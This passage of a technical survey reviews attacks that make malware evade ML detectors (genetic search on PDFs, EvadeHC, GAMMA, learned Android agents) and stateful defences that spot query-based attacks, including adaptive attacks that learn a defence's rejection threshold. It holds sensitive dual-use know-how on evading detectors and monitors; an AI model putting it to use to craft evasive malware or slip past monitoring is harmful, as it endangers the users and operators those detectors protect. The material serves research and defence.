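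An attack on real programs can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the corresponding constraints. So if a defender could show that no permitted change to the features fools the detector, no permitted change to a real program could fool it either. Conversely, an attack in feature space guarantees one on real inputs if the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value without breaking the other constraints. Programs seldom meet this condition, although images nearly do because their features are pixels.

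### How the search changes

When the input is a program, the attacker must keep each candidate file working as well as query the detector. The attacker can run every candidate in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. This is slow, but it allows edits that might break the program. The attacker can instead skip this check and use only edits designed so that they should not break the program, such as adding material that never runs.

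Edits tend to accumulate in attacks on both images and programs. With programs, the attacker has less reason to keep the total change small, because adding content is usually less likely to break the program than removing it, and people don't look at a program the way they look at a photograph. Some methods remove unnecessary additions at the end, mainly because an unusually large file can look suspicious.

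Three studies show how much the results depend on these choices. Xu and colleagues used genetic search to attack two PDF classifiers. Dang, Huang and Chang attacked the same two classifiers with EvadeHC (*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, 2017). Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues attacked two static Windows malware detectors with GAMMA (*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, 2020).

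| | Genetic search, 2016 | EvadeHC, 2017 | GAMMA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files attacked | 500 malicious PDFs | The same 500 | 500 malicious Windows programs |
| Detector's answer | Score | Accept or reject | Score, or label only |
| Check that files work | Sandbox | Sandbox | None, because the additions never run |
| Result | All 500 evaded both classifiers | All 500 evaded both classifiers | Detectors still caught between 4% and 63%, depending on the settings |

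### Genetic search on PDF files

Genetic search keeps a group of altered files, changes each at random and carries the most promising into the next round. Xu and colleagues ranked variants by the classifier's score, but ranked a variant lowest if it no longer showed the original malicious behaviour in the sandbox. They replaced these broken variants with the original file or a good earlier variant, since random edits would almost never repair them. They also saved sequences of edits that had worked on one file and tried them on the next.

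On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. The sandbox accounted for more than 90% of that time. One sequence with a single edit got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, and sequences of up to 45 edits were enough for 400 of the files. The other 100, most of which had higher initial scores, needed between 48 and 354 edits.

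Many of these edits did nothing useful. One sequence of 85 edits got 198 files past Hidost but changed only 23 features. Xu and colleagues didn't trim such sequences, because an attacker who only wants a working, undetected file doesn't need the shortest one.

Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion. In their test, which assumed that attackers can only add features, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Of the 2,859 evasive files that Xu and colleagues found for Hidost, 2,077 combined additions with deletions. But 761 used additions alone, so the developers had also underestimated what an attacker could do by only adding features.

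For 388 of the 500 original files, the variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but variants made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost in only two cases. An attacker with a private copy of Hidost could therefore have evaded PDFrate most of the time without querying it.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make their approach infeasible, but Dang and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a substitute score from yes-or-no answers. They make a long series of random edits to a file and find the edit at which the file stops working and the edit at which the detector starts to accept it. If the detector accepts the file at edit 6 but the file breaks at edit 4, the attack has failed by two edits. If the detector accepts it at edit 3 and the file breaks at edit 5, the version after edit 3 is both accepted and working.

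The gap between the two points measures how close the attacker is to success. EvadeHC picks the series with the most promising gaps, follows each part of the way and tries new random edits from there. It finds each point by binary search, which takes about six tests for a series of 64 edits instead of 64. The search assumes that further edits won't repair a broken file or cause an accepted one to be rejected. If that assumption fails, the attacker wastes one series and carries on with the others.

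Against PDFrate, most files needed no more than 494 detector queries, and the hardest needed up to 786. Most also needed no more than 1,237 sandbox tests. At 45 seconds each, 1,237 tests would take more than 15 hours to run one after another, but Dang and colleagues ran 216 virtual machines in parallel. The defender can't see or limit the sandbox tests.

Dang and colleagues also compared the two searches on stricter versions of the classifiers, which had lower thresholds and so flagged more files. They allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file.

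| Classifier and threshold | EvadeHC, labels only | Genetic search, scores | Random edits, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% | 57% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

Surprisingly, EvadeHC did better despite getting less information from the detector, probably because it gets more from the sandbox. Genetic search uses the sandbox only to check whether a file still works, while EvadeHC also uses it to measure how many more edits the file can take before breaking. The comparison is a little unfair to genetic search, because Dang and colleagues ran it without reusing successful sequences from other files. Even so, withholding scores clearly did not protect these classifiers.

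### Adding harmless content to Windows programs

Demetrio and colleagues avoided the sandbox by adding only content that never runs. They took it from harmless programs, so that the malware would resemble them. Their method looks for the mixture s of additions that makes this total as small as possible within a fixed number of queries:

F(s) = detector's score for the altered file + λ × size of the additions

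λ sets how heavily the attacker penalizes added size. Suppose one candidate scores 0.30 with 900 KB of additions and another scores 0.45 with 300 KB. If λ is 0.0001 per KB, the totals are 0.39 and 0.48, and the attacker prefers the first candidate because its total is lower. If λ is 0.001 per KB, the totals are 1.20 and 0.75, and the attacker prefers the second.

When the detector returns only labels, the method gives every detected file an infinite score. It must first find one large addition that evades detection, and then it uses the remaining queries to make that addition smaller. The marketplace seller's search works the same way, except that the seller reduces visible differences instead of kilobytes. The table gives average results for one of the two kinds of addition the researchers tried.

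| Attacker's information and priority | Decision trees: still detected | Added | MalConv: still detected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, 500 queries, size hardly matters | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| Scores, 500 queries, size matters a lot | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |
| Labels, 30 queries | 31% | 1,080 KB | 4% | 880 KB |
| Labels, 500 queries | 21% | 830 KB | 4% | 490 KB |

With 30 queries and no scores, the attack got most files past both detectors. The other 470 queries made the additions smaller and further reduced detection by the decision trees. MalConv's 4% overstates the attack's effect, because before any attack MalConv caught only 69% of the full collection of 15,000 malicious files, while the decision trees caught 95%.

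The researchers then submitted 200 files to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through about 70 commercial scanners. They had optimised the additions against the decision trees, not against any of these products. The average number of scanners that flagged a file fell from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding random bytes instead reduced it to 40.8, so random changes alone accounted for nearly half of the drop. The effect varied greatly between products, with one scanner's detection rate falling from 93.5% to 30.5% and another's from 83.5% to 73%.

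### Learned agents

All three searches start almost from scratch with each new target. A learned agent is a program that is trained on many files and retains information about which edits work. Researchers have trained such agents on Windows malware for years, and *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses one to simulate an adaptive attacker.

The largest recent test, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), is on Android. It trains an agent on a substitute detector that the attacker has built. At each step, the agent either makes another edit or submits the app. It loses a point for every edit and every rejected submission and gets a large reward for evading the detector, so it learns when a query is worth making. The agent then attacks the real detector, which returns only labels, using at most 20 queries per app.

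McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors and three feature sets in 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. Every attack in the table drew on the same collection of edits, which add code taken from harmless apps. The attacks that need scores got them from the substitute.

| How the attack chooses edits | Success within 20 queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 78.8% | 7.4 |
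| Largest effect on the substitute's score | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Tree search guided by the substitute's score | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| At random | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| Random edits, kept if the substitute's score falls | 56.6% | 11.7 |

Choosing edits at random succeeded on 59.4% of apps, so most of the agent's success came from the set of edits rather than from what it had learned. Earlier studies often introduced new edits and a new search method together, which made it impossible to tell which was responsible for the results.

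The agent's training helped most when the substitute closely resembled the target. When both used the same type of model, the same features and training data from the same period, the agent succeeded on 96.6% of apps with an average of 3.6 queries, while random choice succeeded on 62.6%. Across all pairings, 43.3% of apps evaded the target when the agent had edited them only to fool the substitute. This rose to 78.8% when the agent could keep editing based on the target's responses.

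These query counts are far below the thousands that many label-only image attacks need. The attacker doesn't have to hide the change from people and can make a large edit at each step. But nearly all of these queries are flagged, as in any search that starts from the original. An average of 7.4 queries with a 78.8% success rate means about 6.6 flagged submissions per app, which is a lot for an attacker who loses an account after two or three.

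### Old files and partial defences

The PDF results are now mainly of historical interest. The 500 files exploit flaws published in 2007 and 2009, and Xu and colleagues tested them with Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP. The files came from an archive of 10,980, most of which dropped out because their malicious behaviour didn't appear in the sandbox. That problem may not affect an attacker who can test their own malware properly. Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 working files that remained, so the rest already evaded it without modification.

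Newer data help but don't remove the problem. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on behavioural detectors, uses programs from 2017 and 2019. McFadden and colleagues use apps from 2021 to 2024, but their agent's success depended heavily on the detector's age. It succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the same year as the detector's training data and on 95.4% of malware from three years later. Its success also depended on the definition of malware, rising from 78.8% to 94.1% when four VirusTotal scanners, instead of two, had to flag an app for it to count as malicious.

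Most of these experiments also test one model on its own. A security product may combine a static model with known signatures, the file's reputation and monitoring while the program runs. Demetrio and colleagues say that their additions would not work against a detector that watches behaviour, since the program behaves as before. A VirusTotal scan covers more products than a laboratory test does, but it doesn't show whether those products would stop the program on a customer's computer.

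### Does the altered malware still work?

A success rate for malware attacks should count only files that still function as malware after they are altered, and many studies check this weakly or not at all. *RAMP* (2026), which alters training files for Windows detectors, does not run the altered files, on the grounds that its changes preserve function by design. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that function-preserving attacks succeed 24.9% of the time against its own defence, but the checks it lists concern the file's structure, and a well-formed file can still fail to do anything harmful.

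The Android results are especially open to doubt about whether the altered programs still work. Pierazzi and colleagues report a 100% success rate for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, but only among apps that their tool could alter without errors. They checked the altered apps by installing and starting them. McFadden and colleagues calculate how each edit changes the features but don't run the altered apps, so their 78.8% success rate depends on every edit working as planned.

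In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and found that moving whole pieces of code between apps often produces an app that can't be built, or one with many unplanned features. None of the ten attacks had a reliable test of whether the malicious behaviour survived. Checking that an app installs and starts is little evidence that it did, because much malware works in the background without showing anything on the screen.

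Their own test runs the original and the altered app on a real phone, repeats the same interactions with both, and compares error logs and calls to sensitive system functions. Edits designed to pass this test still roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal. Poor checking has therefore inflated earlier success rates, but attacks can still work when behaviour is checked properly. *Tarallo* also supports this conclusion, with behaviour preserved in 89% of cases.

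Running a variant in a sandbox can also give the wrong answer about whether it still works. When Xu and colleagues ran each unaltered PDF ten times, the behaviour they used as a signature matched the file's most common result in 95% of runs on average, but in only half the runs for the least consistent file. A sandbox test can therefore reject a working variant. It can also accept a broken one if the lost behaviour would have appeared only on a certain date or after a command from the attacker.

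## Can a defender recognise an attack from the sequence of queries?

An incremental search produces many similar queries. The marketplace seller uploads hundreds of slightly different blends of the same two photographs, while an ordinary seller uploads pictures of different things, such as a chair, a lamp and a bicycle. A stateful defence stores earlier queries, or a compressed form of them, and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely. The defender looks for the process of making an adversarial example, and so doesn't have to decide whether any single picture is adversarial, which has proved very hard.

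In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together, in average L2 distance, than random pairs of ordinary pictures. An attacker can't easily avoid sending such similar queries, because estimating the classifier's slope or decision boundary near a picture requires trying other pictures close to it.

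Some attacks give the defender no sequence of queries to recognise. A transfer attack may send the target only one query, the finished adversarial image. Square Attack sometimes succeeds on its first query, which adds stripes to the image, so there is no earlier query to compare it with. Stateful defences therefore work only against searches that take several queries.

### Watching one account at a time

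Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence of this kind. They assume that customers need an account and that each account costs something to open, such as a valid phone number or credit card. The defence works like this:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists.
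2. The defence compares the new list with those from the same account's earlier queries and finds the 50 nearest. It calculates the average distance to these 50.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the defence raises an alarm.
4. The service closes the account and can delete its history.

The encoder learns from two pairs of pictures at a time. One pair contains a picture and an altered copy, for example rotated, shifted or brightened, with encodings e₁ and e₂. The other contains two different pictures, with encodings e₃ and e₄. Training makes this total as small as possible:

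loss = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes the different pictures apart, but only until their distance reaches √10, or about 3.2. Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but an attacker could hide the similarity by shifting each picture slightly.

Chen and colleagues used only benign images to set the threshold, choosing the value at which 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levels off at about 50 neighbours.

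They tested two targeted attacks that see only labels, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

The defence detected both attacks once every 51 queries on average, which is as early as it could, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence does make an attack harder, because the attacker has to open about 288 accounts to finish one picture with the Boundary Attack.

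The minimum of 51 queries is a more serious weakness now than it was in 2019. DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries on ResNet-50, so more than half of its successful searches could end before this defence could raise its first alarm. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that the defence also assumes the service can link queries to identifiable users who hardly cooperate with one another. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker opens a new account after every ban. The defence rejected 6 of the 328 queries in that attack, and the classifier answered the other 322.

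### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight compares each query with everything that anyone has recently sent, so changing accounts doesn't help. The encoder method is too slow for this. With a million stored CIFAR-10 pictures, it took about 12 seconds to check one query, while Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds. Blacklight is faster because it reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value and sorts the results into bins 50 brightness levels wide. Most small changes leave a value in the same bin.
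2. It writes the bin numbers in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time.
3. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that looks random. Identical contents always give the same number, and nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the contents.
4. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of them also appear in any one stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query.

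Changing one value affects only the overlapping windows that contain it. For example, with a window of three, the row of bin numbers 4 1 3 3 0 2 2 5 gives the windows 413, 133, 330, 302, 022 and 225. If the attacker changes the fourth number to 4, the windows become 413, 134, 340, 402, 022 and 225, so three of the six stay the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them.

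Keeping the largest hashes selects windows effectively at random, but always the same ones for the same picture. Near-copies therefore mostly keep the same windows, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret values can't predict which. Blacklight can also look up each hash directly in an index, so the time per query hardly grows with the number of stored pictures.

Li and colleagues ran targeted versions of the eight attacks on four data sets. The table shows five of these attacks on ImageNet. SurFree is a label-only attack that moves along the boundary without estimating a gradient.

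| Attack | Average queries needed without a defence | Average queries to first detection | Attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | 10,293 | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

Blacklight detected every run of every attack. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

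The Boundary Attack failed against Blacklight even with a million queries, although Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the attack's queries on the three smaller data sets. At that rate, an attacker on CIFAR-10 would still get about 36,000 answers from 100,000 queries, nearly six times as many as the attack needs without a defence. The unflagged queries probably come mostly from early in the search, when the steps are still large, and the search stalls once it needs small ones.

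Li and colleagues also adapted the method to film reviews, where it detected three text attacks by their second query, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. *MalProtect* (2023) applies the stateful principle to malware detectors.

### Judging a whole chain of queries

Blacklight would ignore two queries that share 20 of their 50 hashes, even if a hundred such pairs formed a chain. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence, QPA, that evaluates the chain as a whole. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low. It weights each link by the share of hashes the two queries have in common, and scores a connected group by adding up its weights.

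Suppose a customer uploads two nearly identical holiday photographs that share 90% of their hashes. They form a group with one link and a score of 0.9. An attack of 16 queries, each after the first sharing 40% of its hashes with an earlier one, forms a group with 15 links and a score of 6. Blacklight would flag the photographs and miss the attack, even though the attack has a much higher group score.

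QPA uses a statistical test to pick out groups of queries with unusually high scores. A neural network then examines the shape of each group. Attackers tend to send many queries around one picture, move to a slightly better picture and repeat, which produces a tree of regular clusters. The network needs a group of about 15 queries to recognise this shape.

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic and came from NES, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree. PIHA, the third defence in the table, works much like Blacklight but builds its fingerprints from colour and texture.

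| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Flagged queries that belonged to an attack | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| Benign queries flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries to first detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Blacklight's 0.77% false positive rate comes mainly from one test on MNIST, in which it flagged 13% of benign queries. On the other three data sets, it never flagged more than 0.14%.

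The detection rates in *Query Provenance Analysis* are harder to explain. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries and 5% of SurFree's, compared with 95.1% and 97.6% in its developers' tests. For NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, the two papers' rates differ by less than five percentage points. Both teams ran those three attacks with a target class, but the QPA team ran the Boundary Attack and SurFree without one. This is the most obvious difference, and it matters because the marketplace seller doesn't need a particular wrong label either. Yet *Query Provenance Analysis* also reports that Blacklight stopped all of these attacks, which is surprising if it missed at least 95% of the queries in two of them.

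The team trained QPA's neural network on runs of the same six attacks used in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would recognise a new kind of search. QPA needs the network, because without it the false-positive rate in the HopSkipJump tests rose to 5.3%. Waiting for 15 queries also gives fast attacks such as Square Attack time to finish.

### The angle between one change and the next

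*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) examines how the attacker moves from one query to the next instead of how similar the images are. It defines an update as the difference between two consecutive queries and measures the cosine of the angle between consecutive updates, so each measurement requires three queries.

Suppose HopSkipJump probes around a picture x by sending x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is a random direction scaled to length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to each other. The updates are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Each has length √2, so

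cosine = (u₂ − u₁)·(u₃ − u₂) / (√2 × √2) ≈ −1/2

This is an angle of 120 degrees. NES sends its probes in pairs, x + u₁ and x − u₁, followed by x + u₂. The updates, or differences between consecutive queries, are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. The cosine between them is about −0.71, which is an angle of 135 degrees. The picture x cancels out in both cases, which is why a detector trained on one set of pictures can work on another.

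A single angle is not enough evidence of an attack, because three unrelated photographs also give a cosine of about −0.5 on average, for much the same reason. But according to the supplement to *Mind the Gap*, the values for benign CIFAR-10 pictures have a mean of −0.49 and a variance of 0.148 (a standard deviation of 0.38), while an attack's values form narrow peaks. The detector, called GWAD, therefore collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network.

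Park and colleagues tested GWAD on 100,000 queries from each of six attacks: HopSkipJump, NES, SimBA (which changes one pixel at a time), Sign-OPT, Sign-Flip and the Boundary Attack. The attacks targeted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers that were not used to train the detector. GWAD recognised between 99.4% and 100% of the sequences as attacks. With histograms built from 16 queries instead of the usual 256, it still detected at least 99.4% of HopSkipJump and Sign-Flip sequences.

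These figures are for an unbroken stream of attack queries. On a busy service, another customer's picture may arrive between two probes, and the update then becomes the difference between two unrelated pictures. The service must therefore first sort the traffic into separate streams. An add-on from GWAD's developers does this by reducing each picture to a 128-byte outline of its edges and grouping pictures with similar outlines. Its detection rate was above 99% in a test with two interleaved attacks. GWAD therefore still depends on matching similar pictures when many people share the service.

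Park and colleagues say GWAD has a low false-positive rate. They trained it on artificial benign values drawn from normal distributions, not on real customers' queries, but their benign test traffic included film frames, street scenes from a car's cameras and infrared images from aircraft.

### Scores that drift

The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* adds a check to distinguish attacks from legitimate streams of similar queries, such as the near-identical images a security camera sends all day. It groups similar queries using randomly chosen windows, much as Blacklight does, but accepts more false matches at this stage. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector examines the classifier's scores for them. The defender can always see these scores, even if customers get only labels.

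The detector tracks the score of the class that the classifier gave to the first query through the whole group. For a camera watching a car park, the score for "car" might go 0.81, 0.79, 0.82, 0.80. In an attack, it might go 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, because the attacker builds each query on earlier successes. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard way to check whether the values in a series depend on those shortly before them. It raises an alarm if a dependence as strong as the one it finds would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

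The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, Square Attack and SimBA. The researchers hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On average, the detector found nearly all the attack queries on both data sets, while Blacklight found 97% and 91%. The detector identified an attack after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

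The false-positive rates were 0% and 6%, but the paper defines this rate both as the share of benign queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. If each test mixed 50 attack queries with 7,000 benign ones, 6% would mean about 420 false alarms by the first definition and about three by the second. The lower number is more likely because the second definition appears alongside these results, but an operator planning for a million queries a day would need to be sure.

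In a separate test with clearer results, the detector flagged none of 100 harmless sequences, each made up of 50 successive camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 version and 96 in the ImageNet version. The detector might still flag some harmless sequences. For example, as night falls over a car park, the score for "car" may decline as steadily as it would in an attack.

### Reject, ban, delay or mislead

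After an alarm, the service can close the account. An attacker then only has to pay for a new one, but an honest customer may lose a sales history or paid access over a single false alarm. Li and colleagues advise against bans for that reason, and because attackers with many accounts can continue from another.

They recommend rejecting the flagged query and taking no other action, so a false alarm blocks only one upload from an honest seller. This works only if the defence catches nearly every attack query. HopSkipJump needed about 12,400 answers on ImageNet. If the service rejected 98.7% of the attack's queries, the attacker would have to send about 950,000 to get that many answers, and those answers might not be the useful ones. If it rejected only half, about 25,000 would be enough.

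An attacker can also use each rejection to learn what the defence detects and stay just below its threshold, so it matters how quickly and clearly the service reacts. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban, either by a random number of queries or until the account's query count reaches the next number on a fixed schedule. If each number is 10% higher than the last, the attacker gets at most 10% more queries from each account but finds it harder to tell which query triggered the ban. A delay suits bans better than rejections, because the classifier keeps answering in the meantime. An attack that needs only 39 queries may finish before the ban takes effect.

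The service could also return a false answer. Li and colleagues decided against this because convincing false answers need more computation and record-keeping, and the service must avoid giving a correct answer by accident. False answers are also worse for honest customers, who would receive a wrong label with no sign of the error. On the marketplace, a false "accepted" would mean publishing the picture, unless the site shows it only to the seller. A false refusal is easier. If the site gives no reasons, the seller can't tell a refusal by the classifier from one by the stateful defence, so the seller's search treats both as "pistol".

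### False alarms at a million queries a day

Suppose the marketplace receives a million honest uploads a day, and five attackers send 1,000 queries each. If the defence has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and flags 98% of the attackers' queries, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 4,900 correct ones. About 83% of all alarms are then correct, but the correct ones concern only five people, while the false ones may concern 1,000. A site that closed an account at the first alarm could shut out 1,000 honest sellers a day to hinder five attackers.

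When attacks are more efficient, a smaller share of alarms is correct. If the only attack that day takes 39 queries and the defence flags 38 of them, fewer than 4% of the day's alarms are correct.

Waiting for several alarms from the same account would help if false alarms were independent, but they are not. Suppose they were, and the million uploads came from 100,000 sellers with ten each. At 0.1% per upload, a given seller would have about a one in eight million chance of three or more false alarms in a day, so the site would wrongly ban a seller about once every 80 days. In practice, someone selling a set of six identical chairs may trigger several false alarms in a row.

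The measured rates vary enormously with the traffic.

| Defence and benign traffic | False-positive rate | False alarms per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| QPA, average over four data sets | 0.04% | 400 |
| QPA, video frames | 0.23% | 2,300 |
| Blacklight, random ImageNet pictures | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| Blacklight, Flickr photographs for the word "snail" | 1.01% | 10,100 |
| Blacklight, video frames, developers' test | 1.74% | 17,400 |
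| Blacklight, video frames, QPA team's test | 31.68% | 316,800 |

The rates in the last two rows differ 18-fold, although both come from the YouTube Faces collection. Blacklight's developers used more than half a million frames after removing exact duplicates, while the QPA team repeatedly sampled 100 videos. Duplicates made up less than 6% of the frames, so removing them explains little of the gap. Differences in settings may account for the rest. An operator can't rely on either published rate and has to measure the rate on their own traffic.

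Repeated uploads are a problem even without video. In the Flickr test, Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 photographs for each of 20 search words and removed an average of 1,036 exact copies per word, or 1.3%. That is more than three times the average false-positive rate of 0.37% on the remaining photographs. On a live service, such copies would come from sellers who all use the manufacturer's photograph or from apps that resend an upload after a lost connection. A service that always gives the same answer to the same picture could safely ignore exact copies, because an attacker learns nothing from submitting a picture twice.

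Edited copies are harder to exempt from blocking. If the site wrongly refuses an honest seller's photograph of a chair, the seller will probably crop or brighten it and try again, perhaps several times. This is the same behaviour as a small incremental attack by hand, and a similarity score doesn't measure intent. The stateful defence may therefore block people whose images the classifier has already wrongly refused.

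Matching across all accounts makes accidental matches more likely, because each new picture is compared with more stored ones. Blacklight's rate of 0.37% comes from a test with a million pictures. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation system, where the rate could be much higher unless the operator required closer matches.

A defence that requires closer matches before it flags queries misses more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false-positive rate. The limit is too loose to help much in choosing a threshold. Even with no false positives, it would allow a defence to flag any two queries closer together than the average pair of ordinary pictures, and typical attack queries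 are many times closer than that. The paper also reports more informative measurements, using up to a million pictures. Blacklight and PIHA could detect more attack queries only by flagging more benign ones, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's probes became larger.

### Storage and privacy

Storing the query history costs little. The encoder method needs 512 bytes per query. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a customer sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the stored encodings would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most 14 cents a month at 2019 prices. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, about 1% of an uncompressed ImageNet picture, and a million fit into about two gigabytes. But a service that received 300 million pictures a day would add about 480 gigabytes of fingerprints daily.

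Deleting old queries limits storage but helps patient attackers, who can wait for the deletion and then continue. QPA clears its history every 24 hours. *Query Provenance Analysis* estimates that an attacker who stopped each day just before detection would need 333 days per picture, based on an average of 6,721 queries per attack. That average includes some very slow attacks. In the same experiments, Square Attack needed 346 queries on ImageNet and QPA detected it after about 18, so an attacker using it this way would need less than three weeks per picture.

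Keeping queries for longer closes this gap but reduces customers' privacy. People send medical scans, identity documents and family photographs to image classifiers, and many expect the service to discard them after answering. Chen and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to store encodings instead of pictures. But encodings are not anonymous, because they are designed to preserve what a picture looks like and the defence has to store them under the customer's account.

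Blacklight's fingerprints reveal much less, and the defence doesn't need to record who sent the queries. But anyone who obtains both the fingerprints and the secret values can check whether a picture passed through the service by computing its fingerprint and looking for a match. The operator should keep the secret values separate from the fingerprints and change them whenever the history is cleared. Once the old values are deleted, nobody can use leftover fingerprints to check for a picture, but the defence also can't use them to recognise an attack that resumes after the change.

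## How well do query-tracking defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from attacks that ignore the defence. A real attacker may have read the paper describing it, and will at least notice when a service starts rejecting uploads. *The Adaptive Arms Race* repeats a basic rule of computer security, that a defence should still work when its mechanism is public. An operator can quickly replace Blacklight's secret salt if it leaks, but can't make the published design secret again.

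Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker can also experiment on a fixed defence, learn how it reacts and then exploit the pattern, even without seeing how it works inside.

### What a fair test has to fix

A service that rejected every upload would cut any attack's success rate to zero, so evaluators have to report false alarms at the same settings. They also have to set the query budget, the largest permitted change, the number of accounts and what happens after a rejection.

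These terms can change the result drastically. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested their account-based defence, the Boundary Attack triggered it about 288 times per picture. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, needed only 14 accounts per picture for the same attack on the same defence. The main difference is probably the goal. Chen and colleagues wanted a particular wrong label and limited how much each pixel could change, while Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label and limited only the L2 distance.

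How a test treats rejected queries matters just as much. In the baseline test by Feng and colleagues, an attack counts as a failure once one query is rejected. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* applies the same rule in its test of DPAttack against Blacklight. A real attacker would try a different query. When Feng and colleagues allowed this and changed nothing else, SurFree's success rate against Blacklight on ImageNet rose from 0% to 71%. Rejected queries should still count towards the budget, because the attacker has to send them and may lose an account over them.

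### Rejections reveal the threshold

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks against four defences: the account-based one, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. IIoT-SDA protects a malware detector for industrial devices by rejecting programs that resemble the account's earlier submissions. They allowed up to 100,000 queries and perturbations of up to 0.05 for images and 0.2 for malware. Each test used 100 inputs.

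The adapted attacks, known as OARS, use the defence's responses to work out how close a query can be to an earlier one before the defence rejects it. The attacker can search for this limit much as they search for the classifier's boundary, then keep queries just far enough apart to get answers. They don't need to know which defence the service uses.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks.

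| Defence and data | Attack stops at first rejection | Attack replaces rejected queries | Attack also adjusts the distance between queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0–79% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 0–71% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | 0% | 0–93% | 73–100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 0–90% | 67–99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 0–100% | 46–100% |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 0–39% | 0–100% | 70–100% |
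| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 10–97% | 30–100% |

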